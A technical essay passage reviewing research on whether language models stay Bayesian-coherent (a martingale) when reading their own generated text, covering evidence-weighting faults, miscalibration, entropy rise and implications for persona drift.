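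Lower temperature and instruction tuning (a form of post-training) both reduced entropy and increased log loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low. Altered sampling and post-training therefore have similar effects on entropy, and an experimenter has to restore unaltered sampling to tell them apart. Entropy also can't show which character became more likely, because a model can become more predictable by being reliably kind or cruel.

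### Giving evidence the wrong weight

A model's belief can drift even when its words occur at exactly the predicted frequencies, if it updates on them incorrectly. Suppose it squares the likelihoods, which amounts to counting every turn twice. From even odds, a warm turn then raises the probability of Hero to 80% instead of 66.7%, and a cold turn lowers it to 10% instead of 25%. The expected probability after one turn is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

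That small rise suggests a drift towards Hero, but the pattern is different for other starting points. The table also includes a model that underweights evidence by taking the square root of the likelihoods.

| Hero's starting probability | Average after one turn, likelihoods squared | Average after one turn, square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 49.8% |
| 90% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
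| 99% | 98.1% | 99.1% |

Over-weighting evidence mostly raises the probability of the less likely character, because a turn that contradicts a confident belief can move it much further than a turn that confirms it. For example, a single turn can raise a villain's probability from 1% to 1.9%. Under-weighting evidence favors the more likely character. Neither fault depends on whether the character is good or bad, but if the good character starts out far more likely, over-weighting will look like a drift towards evil.

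Average squared movement in belief should equal the average fall in uncertainty, so a gap between the two helps to identify these faults. The comparison doesn't help on the first turn from even odds, where both averages are 0.118 for the model that squares its likelihoods. On the second turn, that model's average squared movement is 0.059, while its uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.032.

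Augenblick and Rabin simulated readers who start at even odds and receive twenty signals, each right three times in four. When readers multiplied the strength of each signal (its log-odds) by 1.25, their beliefs moved 27% more than their uncertainty fell, and when they multiplied it by 0.75, their beliefs moved 27% less than their uncertainty fell.

Real models have shown errors in both directions. Samanta and colleagues showed models 100 tosses of a coin, one at a time, and recorded the predicted chance of heads. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the coin was biased. These errors concern a coin's bias, so they don't establish how the same models weigh evidence about a character.

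For personas, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits a rule in which N examples of a character's answers provide evidence in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is positive. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count only ten times as much as one. This apparent under-weighting may be partly justified, because answers to similar questions overlap in what they reveal, and an ideal reader would also discount the overlap.

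#### When the error depends on the evidence

A model might misjudge only some kinds of evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares how much a language model's confidence changes after advice with how much an ideal Bayesian's would. Advice against the model's first answer changed its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, while supporting advice changed it by 1.095 times the ideal amount.

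One-sided errors like this produce larger drifts because little offsets the exaggeration. If a model updated correctly on warm turns but squared the likelihoods of cold ones, average belief in Hero would fall from 50% to 44% in one turn. However, the advice in that experiment came from outside the model, and a model may react differently to a cold turn of its own.

The strength of the evidence could also matter. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people treat very weak signals as about twice as strong as they are but underestimate strong ones. The change from overestimating to underestimating came at signals that are right 64% of the time. Applying their fitted curve to Hero and Rogue would raise belief in Hero from 50% to 50.8% in a turn, because the curve weakens the strong evidence of a cold turn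 more than the milder evidence of a warm one.

If language models shared this human bias, it would tend to favour a character who reveals himself gradually, like Nardo's luigi, over one who reveals himself in a single outburst, like his waluigi. It would also make total movement a poor test. Excess movement from weak evidence could hide a shortage from strong evidence, so movement has to be measured separately for weak and strong evidence.

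### Counting recent text more than old

A model may also read each new turn correctly but give too little weight to what it had already concluded. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe this by raising the old belief to a power γ before each update:

Weakened belief ∝ (old belief)^γ

The model remembers perfectly when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, odds of 99 to 1 in favour of Hero shrink to about 62.5 to 1, so Rogue rises from 1% to 1.6% before the next turn arrives. If the model then predicts from this weakened belief, its own sample adds no drift on average, so all of the drift comes from forgetting and moves the belief towards even odds. After ten turns with no evidence, Rogue would be at 17%. A full context window, which drops the oldest text entirely, is the extreme case discussed earlier.

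Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin study people who underweight their prior beliefs in this way in *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019). Their beliefs follow the latest signals and may not converge, and evidence that supports a belief can even weaken it. For example, with γ = 0.7, a warm turn, which supports Hero, lowers a reader's confidence in Hero from 99% to 98%.

Discounting old beliefs produces more movement in belief, relative to the fall in uncertainty, than over-weighting evidence does. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, multiplying the log-odds of the old belief by 0.75 at each step produced 2.44 times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty. Someone who discounts old beliefs also eventually remains less certain than an ideal reader would be, while someone who over-weights evidence becomes more certain.

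Another test is to swap the order of the turns. A warm turn and a cold turn should leave Hero at 40% in either order, but with γ = 0.9, warm then cold gives 38% and cold then warm gives 43%. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a related failure in models that decide whether to convict a defendant. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, and the order of the evidence still mattered even when the prompt told the models to use Bayesian updating.

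#### Is the discount really a fault?

Zhang and colleagues fitted γ to six models and found values below 1 throughout. They gave the models either 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face changed halfway, or 100 numbers whose average changed halfway. It is right to discount old observations if you know that a source can change, so the fitted values could reflect a sensible assumption. A test for a fault would need a source that the model has good reason to think is fixed.

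Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also switched coins halfway through, from one that landed heads 75% of the time to one that landed heads 25% of the time. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning also lowered γ for Gemma-2-2B, but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral-7B. Mixed results from three pairs of models can't establish a general effect of post-training.

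Their version of the discount applies to counts of heads and tails, so it also has a different effect. If the counts are 6 and 4, a discount of 0.9 reduces them to 5.4 and 3.6, and the predicted chance of heads is still 60%. Adding a toss drawn from that prediction keeps the chance at 60% on average. Extra weight on recent tosses therefore causes no directional drift here, as with the urn whose batches of balls grow.

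The model would still behave oddly if it read its own coin tosses back. With γ = 0.47, all the past tosses together carry about as much weight as two new ones, so each new toss changes the prediction a lot. These changes don't get smaller as the tosses accumulate, and each run can settle only on endless heads or endless tails, with 60% of runs settling on heads.

### Coherent but wrong

The faults in updating described so far make a model incoherent, because its later beliefs disagree on average with its earlier ones. A model is miscalibrated when its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text it is meant to predict. The test Kim and colleagues use checks only for incoherence.

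Either fault can occur alone. Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested gave heads a higher probability than tails before seeing any tosses. Base models typically gave heads 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. These predictions are poorly calibrated, but if a model expects heads 70% of the time and also writes heads 70% of the time, its prediction should not change on average. The model that gave Rogue an absurd 90% probability at the start of a nursery story is a more extreme example.

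#### How little miscalibration it takes

Training can leave such a large error in place because the penalty for it is tiny, even though developers penalise the model for every bad prediction. Suppose 1% of real texts with a certain opening end with the villain in charge, while 90% of the model's continuations of that opening do. The model's excess loss is the average, over real texts, of ln(true probability / model's probability).

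Sort the texts by their endings. The 99% of real texts that end well share only 10% of the model's probability, which costs ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.29 nats on average. The other 1% share 90% of it, which saves ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50 nats. The total is

0.99 × 2.29 − 0.01 × 4.50 ≈ 2.2 nats

Errors within either group can only add to this, so 2.2 nats is the minimum for the whole text. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.0002 nats per token. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a loss of about 3.2 nats per token, roughly 14,000 times as much. If the opening occurs in only one training text out of a thousand, the error adds about 0.0000002 nats per token to the average loss over the whole collection.

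*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this warning. By the paper's inequality, the frequency of any event in the model's texts differs from its true frequency by at most √(2 × excess loss over the whole text). For the inequality to guarantee that the share of villain endings is off by no more than one percentage point, the excess loss must be at most 0.00005 nats for the whole text, or five billionths of a nat per token over 10,000 tokens.

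A low loss therefore can't rule out a large change in how stories end, but it doesn't make one likely, because the same 2.2 nats could come from thousands of slightly wrong guesses about punctuation. Checking for the error directly means letting the model continue many real openings and comparing how often each character wins.

A steady lean within the text adds just as little to the loss. If real turns are warm 60% of the time and the model writes warm ones 70% of the time, its excess loss is 0.023 nats per turn. With 100-token turns, that is again about 0.0002 nats per token, although belief in Hero rises by 4.2 points at the first turn.

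### Telling the faults apart

Squared movement alone can't identify a fault. It exceeds the fall in uncertainty when average belief moves towards 50% and falls short when average belief moves away from 50%, whatever the cause. If belief in Hero is at 90% and the model writes too many warm turns, squared movement falls short, just as it could if the model under-weighted evidence. The experimenter can tell these faults apart by giving the model text at the frequencies it predicts, which stops drift caused by how the model writes but not drift caused by how it reads.

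The table takes one fault at a time and assumes fixed speakers and a separate measurement of belief.

| Fault | Average belief | Squared movement compared with the fall in uncertainty | Does it matter who wrote the text? | Comparison with real continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting belief, correct updating | Level on the model's own text | Equal on the model's own text | Yes: real authors' text corrects the belief, and the model's own does not | Wrong share of endings, already predictable from the opening belief |
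| Another author's text in the context | Moves on that author's turns only | Larger or smaller on those turns | Yes: the drift stops when the model writes alone | The model's own continuations match |
| Altered sampling | Moves towards speakers who use the favoured words | Larger or smaller, depending on who leads | Yes: only the altered text causes drift | Matches once sampling is unaltered |
| Reward beyond an output's frequency, with reading unchanged | Moves towards speakers who use the rewarded words | Larger or smaller, depending on who leads | Yes: the model's own text causes drift even with unaltered sampling | Rewarded words are too common from the first turn, but not in the base model |
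| Over-weighted evidence | Mostly moves towards even odds | Larger, except on a first turn from 50% | No: the same words have the same effect | The first turn matches, then the text commits to a character too soon |
| Under-weighted evidence | Mostly moves away from even odds | Smaller, except on a first turn from 50% | No: the same words have the same effect | The first turn matches, then the text commits too slowly |
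| Old beliefs discounted | Moves towards even odds, even after uninformative turns | Much larger, and belief need not settle | No, but the order of the turns matters | Characters change more often than in real texts |

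## Do language models pass direct tests of the martingale property?

In the most direct test, researchers give a model some data, let it add to the data by sampling from its own predictions, and check over many runs whether its average prediction moves. Falck and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on six models, all released by 2023: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has built on the method.

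### Extending a list of coin tosses

In the simplest task, the prompt described independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and listed 20, 50 or 100 real tosses as ones and zeros. The model then generated separate continuations of the same list, usually 200 of them. The prompt needed to describe the tosses as independent because a model that expects people to avoid repeats would be right to fail the test.

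Falck and colleagues also removed any sign of which tosses the model had generated and which were real. GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface that labels who wrote what, so they requested one toss at a time and moved each into the user's part of the prompt. The test therefore shows how a model treats its own samples when they look like outside data. A chatbot could behave differently when its replies are labelled as its own.

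They calculated two statistics for each set of continuations. The first is the share of ones in the first half minus the share in the second half, which should average zero. The second measures whether a one is followed by another one as often on the next toss as several tosses later. This detects some faults that the first misses. For example, the model described earlier that avoids repeats produces ones on half of its tosses throughout, but a one is less often followed by another one on the next toss than on later tosses.

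To decide how much deviation was too much, they ran the same procedure on an ideal Bayesian that initially considers every bias equally likely. A model failed if its statistic fell outside the range containing 95% of the Bayesian's results.

Most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the original list, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when the continuation was twice as long as the list. In the longest runs, which covered only the models with downloadable weights, the models generated 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones, and the share of ones kept rising as the list grew.

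Passing the short test does not rule out the drift seen in the long one. With a fair coin and 50 generated tosses, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 1 percentage point over 200 runs. A model that drifted by 1 point every 25 tosses would often pass, but if it continued at that rate, it would drift 40 points over 1,000 tosses.

Falck and colleagues expected errors to accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. This explains why long runs fail more often, but not why they fail in the same direction. A bias toward the token "1" could explain the direction if the real tosses gradually had less influence on the model's predictions and the bias had more, but the experiment didn't test this.

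They also discarded runs with unusually high or low averages before calculating the statistics. Discarding extremes can distort a test of the martingale property, because a martingale can depend on rare large moves to balance common small ones. This rule ignores the order of the tosses within a run, however, so for an exchangeable model it cannot create a difference between the first half and the second. It could still hide a fault that appears only in extreme runs.

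### Numbers, patients and uncertainty

The second task replaced coin tosses with numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean the model had to infer. When the true mean was −1 and the models generated 50 numbers after seeing 100 real ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the true mean was 0, models often passed over the same length.

GPT-3.5's average was steady enough to pass, but its numbers were too close together to come from the right model of the data. An ideal Bayesian's new numbers must have a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of the curve itself. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71.

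In the third task, the prompt listed patients and recorded whether each had a fever and whether each had a new disease. Patients with a fever had a 70% chance of a positive diagnosis, and the others had a 30% chance. Even with the data written in words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the Bayesian reference when they continued the list.

A separate test measured whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the right rate with more data. Each continuation of a list of coin tosses implies an estimate of the coin's bias, and the spread of these estimates measures the model's uncertainty. For an ideal Bayesian, four times as many real tosses should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but came closer to the expected rate for Mistral-7B and the larger version of GPT-3.

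GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. A strong prior close to the true bias could explain this, but such a prior would also keep the spread small after many tosses, and GPT-3.5's spread was too large by then. So it is hard to describe GPT-3.5 as a good Bayesian with an unusual prior.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only two instruction-tuned models. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning may have made them less Bayesian. GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3 are similar enough to be worth comparing, but one pair of models can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from other differences between them. In contrast, further training on similar data brought the smaller GPT-3 closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some of the checks.

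### Answering the same question again and again

Kim and colleagues ran the test on multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They asked a model to list 100 answers to one question, one letter per line, and the model chose each letter with its earlier ones in view. They call this procedure prompted predictive resampling. Because each question had only four or five options, they could read the model's exact probability for each option instead of estimating it from samples.

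They first show the result for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities of the options changed markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. In measurements on 50 questions from three question sets, the probabilities drifted early for both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

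The drift shrank when they put "seed answers" at the start of the list in the prompt. These were the letters the model gave when they asked it the question in the ordinary way several times, each in a separate conversation.

They also trained the drift out of the model. Let p⁽ᵏ⁾ be the model's forecast for the answer k places ahead, averaged over many continuations. The training loss compares two such forecasts:

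Loss = average of H(p⁽ˡᵃᵗᵉʳ⁾, p⁽ᵉᵃʳˡⁱᵉʳ⁾)

Here H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the earlier forecast matches the later one. The program treats the later forecast as a fixed target, so training moves the earlier forecast towards it. If the forecasts agreed for every history and every distance, the answers would be c.i.d. and the predictions would form a martingale, but training only compared forecasts up to six answers apart.

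Kim and colleagues prove that a small gap between the forecasts implies a small violation. But even if the KL divergence between two forecasts is only 0.02 nats, the probability of an answer can differ by up to 10 percentage points.

Llama's training used lists for only 20 CommonsenseQA questions. This training greatly reduced drift on the other two question sets as well, and seed answers reduced it further. The table shows the effects on Llama's accuracy and on its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right.

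| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, AI2-ARC | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked directly | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% | 0.107 |
| List of answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 0.127 |
| List with one seed | 74.0% | 77.8% | 59.2% | 0.152 |
| List with five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% | 0.197 |
| Trained model with five seeds | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 0.067 |

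On CommonsenseQA, adding seeds reduced the drift but worsened calibration, which training then improved. Kim and colleagues therefore say that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not make a model well calibrated. Their loss makes a belief stable whether or not it is correct.

They also caution that the graph of average probabilities can't prove that the predictions form a martingale. A martingale must have a stable average, but other predictions can have one too, such as those of the model that avoids repeating coin tosses.

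Their main drift measure is stricter. It starts from particular histories and compares the forecast for the next answer with forecasts further ahead. However, they drew those histories from the five most likely ones at each length, so the test provides little evidence about what happens after an unusual start. Unusual starts, such as a villain's first cold turn after a long run of kindness, may be the ones that matter for persona drift.

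The measure also records the size of a change but not its direction. That makes sense for answer letters, since C stands for a different answer in every question. A low score is therefore good evidence against drift, but a high score doesn't show that the model favours any particular kind of answer.

#### Is the model only working out the task?

The early drift could be harmless if the model needs a few lines to work out what sort of list this strange request calls for. The prompt asks for letters drawn at random according to the model's confidence, gives sample lists to show the format, and tells the model to ignore its earlier answers. A model that followed this last instruction would give the same probabilities on every line, with no drift.

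But uncertainty about the task cannot by itself explain the drift. The task is a hidden variable, like the speaker, so the same cancellation applies. If the model assigns some probability to listing sincere answers and some to listing random letters, each letter it writes shifts those probabilities, but its prediction stays the same on average.

The excuse works only if the model expects early lines to differ from later ones. For example, people who list possible answers might put the best one first and then turn to alternatives. A model that had learned this habit would show early drift without updating badly, because its items would not be exchangeable. The experiment can't distinguish this habit from faulty updating, although the prompt is a request for independent draws, which gives the model a good reason not to expect such a pattern.

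The list format affects more than the first few lines. In long lists without seeds, which had time to settle, Llama chose the right answer to only half of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 78% when it was asked directly. Given this drop in accuracy, it is hard to see why the settled state should count as the model's true belief, as Kim and colleagues describe it.

Seeds also do more than make beliefs settle faster. Kim and colleagues argue that seeds leave the average final belief unchanged, by the law of total expectation. This would be right if the seeds came from the model's predictions under the list-making prompt, but they come from a direct question, which gives different predictions, so they act like text from another author. A model unsure which of the two tasks it has would, on average, give the sincere task a higher probability after seeing sincere answers. The jump in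 accuracy from 50% to 78% is what we would expect if something similar happened in Llama.

In another experiment, OLMo-3.1-32B wrote a series of worked solutions to each maths or science problem instead of a list of letters, and the researchers tracked the average of its internal representations over many runs. These averages also changed most at the start, then steadied. This suggests that early instability is not limited to lists of single letters, though a change in representation might reflect different wording as well as a different belief about the answer.

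### Do position encodings explain the failures?

Transformers use position encodings to represent where each token stands in the text. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures that Falck and colleagues found to these encodings. If a model's calculation depends on the position of each toss, the same tosses in a different order can lead to different predictions, whereas an exchangeable Bayesian would make the same prediction for any order. Chlon and colleagues derive a violation that shrinks roughly like (log n)/n as the number of tosses n grows.

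The argument depends on a lemma that the martingale property and indifference to order are equivalent. For a model that samples from itself, neither implies the other. In the urn whose batches of balls grow, the share of red is a martingale even though the order of the draws matters. In the urn that squares the counts, the order of past draws makes no difference, but the chance of red is not a martingale. With two red balls and one blue, that chance is 80%, and it averages 82% after one draw. So a network could still drift without position encodings, and having them doesn't mean it will drift.

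Their measure of the violation is also a problem because it uses the expected logarithm of the model's probabilities, which changes even for an ideal Bayesian, since learning makes text more predictable. When Hero and Rogue start at even odds, the expected log-probability is −0.673 before the first turn and averages −0.659 before the second, although the prediction does not change on average.

A revised version of the paper has better evidence for a narrower claim. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses, some with one of four kinds of position encoding and some with none. Reordering the tosses changed the predictions by a small but measurable amount with each of the four encodings, and by no more than rounding error without one.

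They then changed the position numbers inside Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model, so that every example in the prompt appeared to start at the same place. On a prediction task where order was irrelevant, this cut the variance between orderings about 21-fold and raised the model's loss only from 0.616 to 0.636. On a control task where order mattered, it raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

These results show that position encodings are a major source of sensitivity to order, but not that they are the cause of drift. The experiments reordered examples supplied by the researchers and didn't measure whether the average moves as the model adds its own. The results also don't explain why long lists of coin tosses drifted towards one rather than zero.

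The revised paper also argues that a model can break exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction, averaged over orderings, was within about 0.002 bits of the Bayesian one. That error is very small for a single toss, but if it occurred at every step, it would add up to about 1.5 nats over 1,000 tosses. In the villain endings example, 2.2 nats spread over a long text was enough to raise an outcome from 1% to 90%. Good prediction at each step therefore doesn't show whether a model drifts in a long text it writes itself.

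### Poor priors and sound updates

Models did better in the coin-toss experiments by Gupta and colleagues, who gave them real tosses and found that their predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule once there was enough evidence. The deviations came mainly from poor starting beliefs, such as the preference for heads described earlier, and less from faulty updates.

This is consistent with the failures on self-generated lists, because the two experiments test different things. Suppose a model starts by predicting a 70% chance of heads and gives that belief the weight of ten tosses. After 90 real tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, its prediction falls to 52%. If it generates the 90 tosses itself, its prediction stays at 70% on average.

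A poor prior therefore can't explain the failures on long lists. Some other fault must cause them, and it may be too small to notice in an experiment that compares the model's predictions with a Bayesian's, one toss at a time.

### Does a model argue itself further into its first opinion?

*Martingale Score* applies the rule to reasoning in ordinary language. It covers questions from two forecasting sites, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves.

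Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability for the proposition after each step. The study then fitted a straight line to the changes:

Change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the earlier belief doesn't predict the change, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which the study calls belief entrenchment.

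For step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. With a score of 0.103, the average change in a single step would be about 6 percentage points higher for a belief of 80% than for a belief of 20%.

The pattern was weaker in debates. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. Asking models to think critically barely changed the average score. Step-by-step reasoning produced only three negative scores, all when models were instructed to argue exclusively for their existing view.

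Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. In the fit for step-by-step forecasting, predictions were slightly better than chance at a score of zero and worse than chance at a score of 0.04. This supports the idea that the score measures a real defect, although poor reasoning might cause both the entrenchment and the bad forecasts.

#### Would an ideal Bayesian score zero here?

The test results don't necessarily show whether language models satisfy the martingale property, because the researchers altered how most of the models sampled. They set the temperature to 0.1 for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a choice that a model would otherwise make 60% of the time became one it made 98% of the time.

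If this were applied to whole turns by Hero and Rogue, it would entrench the starting belief of even a perfect updater. If Hero starts at 90%, the model nearly always writes a warm turn, and average belief in Hero rises to 94.7%. If Hero starts at 10%, the model writes a cold turn 92% of the time, and average belief falls to 4.8%. A line plotting the change in belief against the starting belief for these two cases has a slope of about 0.12, slightly above the average score for disputed opinions. Programs apply temperature to tokens, not whole arguments, so the effect in the study could be quite different in size, but it would probably have the same direction.

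Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception because the researchers ran it at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Its score for step-by-step reasoning was still positive in all nine combinations, significantly so in eight, so low temperature can't be the whole explanation.

The way the study measures belief is a more serious difficulty. The judge estimates how likely the proposition is after reading the argument so far. A model that had already made up its mind might begin with background and state its conclusion only later. The judge's probability would then move steadily in the direction suggested by the first few sentences, even though the model's belief had not changed. Random errors by the judge are less of a concern because they push the score down. If the first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower.

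The score can also miss the kind of drift that matters in persona research. If reasoning raised every belief by 5 points, whatever its starting value, the slope would be zero and the whole effect would appear in β₀, which the score excludes. A model could therefore become steadily more favourable to one character and still receive a perfect Martingale Score.

### What a test on speakers would need

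These experiments concern coins, numbers, diagnoses, answers and opinions, and none measures a belief about who is speaking. They show that models can violate the martingale property, sometimes in a consistent direction, but we can't infer from a preference for the token "1" whether a model is more likely to adopt a villainous persona.

Applying the method to speakers requires characters whose habits the experimenter knows. One way would be to show a model many turns by Hero and Rogue, explain that a fair coin has chosen one of them to write the next text, and let the model write it. If the model has learned their habits correctly, its belief in Hero follows from its predicted chance of a warm turn:

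Belief in Hero = (chance of a warm turn − 0.4) / 0.4

A prediction of 60% corresponds to a belief of 50%. But the conversion magnifies errors. If the model overestimates the warmth of both characters by 1 percentage point, its apparent belief in Hero rises by 2.5 points, so the experimenter would need to check the model's predictions for each character separately.

The test would also need many runs. If belief starts at 50%, it should end near 0% or 100% in each run of a long text, so the average over 200 runs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Only a drift of roughly 7 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 10,000 runs.

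## How do models respond to reading back their own text?

When Hero and Rogue start at even odds, the model's predictions become slightly more certain as it writes. Their average entropy falls from 0.673 nats before the first turn towards 0.587 over a long text. The average never rises, though entropy can rise in a single run because a cold first turn leaves warm and cold equally likely.

The same is true of any stationary source, meaning one whose statistics are the same at every position in the text. Extra context can't raise average entropy, so a reader who has seen the last 100 words predicts the next one at least as well as a reader who has seen only the last 99. In a stationary text, predicting a word from the 99 before it is equally hard on average at every position, including when those 99 words begin the text. So the 101st word is, on average, no harder to predict than the 100th.

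Human text is roughly stationary, but not exactly, because documents have openings and endings. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found a small but significant dependence between characters that are far apart, so distant context still helps prediction a little. Cao and colleagues found that models' log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly over about 1,000 tokens. If a model's own text becomes less predictable to that model as it goes on, the model is no longer imitating human text well.

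### Why does entropy rise in base models?

In 2019, Braverman and colleagues found that all four models they examined had higher entropy on their own long texts than on human text. Expressed as an effective number of equally likely words, GPT-2's entropy rose from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 on its own. The smallest increase among the four models was from 28.1 to 34.7.

They also proved a limit on how far entropy can stray. Let ε be the model's average excess loss per token. As Cao and colleagues restate the result, entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as

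ε + √(εt)

leaving out a factor that depends on the size of the vocabulary. With ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.01 after one token, 0.1 after 100 and 1 after 10,000. The formula is an upper limit, not a forecast.

Braverman and colleagues' worst case is a model that writes perfectly, except that at each word it has a small chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. If that chance is 1/T in a text of T words, about 63% of the model's texts turn random before they end. Yet its excess loss on human text is at most about 1 nat for the whole text, because it gives every human text at least (1 − 1/T)ᵀ ≈ 37% of that text's true probability.

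This model is still coherent. It is a mixture of speakers who break down at different points, or never, and it can update its probabilities for them exactly by Bayes' rule. However, its prior gives too much weight to speakers who break down. Rising entropy is therefore evidence that a model is miscalibrated against human text, but it doesn't show that the model updates wrongly.

#### Does a larger model do better?

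Cao and colleagues compared entropy with log loss, as described earlier, in 19 base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. For each setting, they drew 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the text went on, but the log loss on human continuations did not.

They also found that the gap between the two shrinks as models get larger, and that it shrinks faster for code than for prose. If the gap is proportional to model size raised to some power, that power is the scaling exponent. The exponent was about −0.05 for prose, so a model ten times as large has a gap only 11% smaller. For code it was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the gap.

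Their explanation starts from rare tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ. In their simplified setting, a model learns from m tokens and then generates text normally until it produces a token it saw only once in training. It has not learned what follows such a token, so it produces high-entropy text from then on. If the chance of this happening is q per token, average entropy after t generated tokens at first rises in proportion to q × t.

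With more training data, q falls like m^(1/α − 1). When α is 1.5, ten times as much data roughly halves q. When α is close to 1, more data hardly helps, because a larger collection keeps bringing in new rare words. The predictions are fairly close to the measurements:

| Text | α | Predicted scaling exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
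| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because developers now finish pre-training on better and less varied text.

The simplified setting also leaves out the fact that human authors use rare words. If every rare token derailed the model, its log loss would also rise when it reads human text, but it doesn't. The account therefore holds only if rare tokens are more disruptive when the model picks them. That is plausible, since a human author has a reason for using an odd word, while a model that samples one by chance may put it where it makes no sense.

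Qwen2.5-14B repeated itself or copied its training text in Wikipedia continuations with an entropy below 1 nat per token. Continuations around 2.5 nats read well, and those around 5 nats or more were incoherent. An average curve can't show whether every text gets a little worse or a growing minority breaks down completely.

### Rising, level or falling?

G. and Lindsey found no such rise when they let the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text. Entropy stayed roughly level at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a higher one.

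Their curve is based on only 20 continuations per temperature. If one text in twenty breaks down, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, so their result is compatible with a rise caused by rare breakdowns. Cao and colleagues' 5,000 samples per setting are much stronger evidence about the average.

A different weakness of their measurement is that they sampled from the full models but calculated the probabilities using copies with weights rounded to 4 bits. This makes the sampled tokens look more surprising than they were under the full models. The rounding would raise the whole curve, but it could explain the slope only if it distorted the probabilities more later in the text.

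By contrast, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that entropy usually falls over the course of a text, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, entropy jumped, then fell again as the model continued.

Their sampling explains much of the difference. At each step, they kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. The effect of this setting, which they call mild, accumulates over a text. If the discarded tokens held 10% of the probability at every step, only about one in 38,000 samples drawn without this cutoff would reach 100 tokens without including any of them. The cutoff removes rare tokens that might derail a text, and the tokens that remain are less surprising than the model's full predictions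 imply.

| Measurement | Sampling | Entropy along the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, base models | unaltered | rises |
| G. and Lindsey, base model | unaltered | roughly level |
| G. and Lindsey, base model | low temperature | falls |
| Yang and colleagues, base and post-trained models | unlikely tokens removed | usually falls |

Only the first two rows cover text that a model sampled in the way the proof assumes. The sampling was altered in the other two, so a fall in entropy there shows little about how the model would behave without the alteration.

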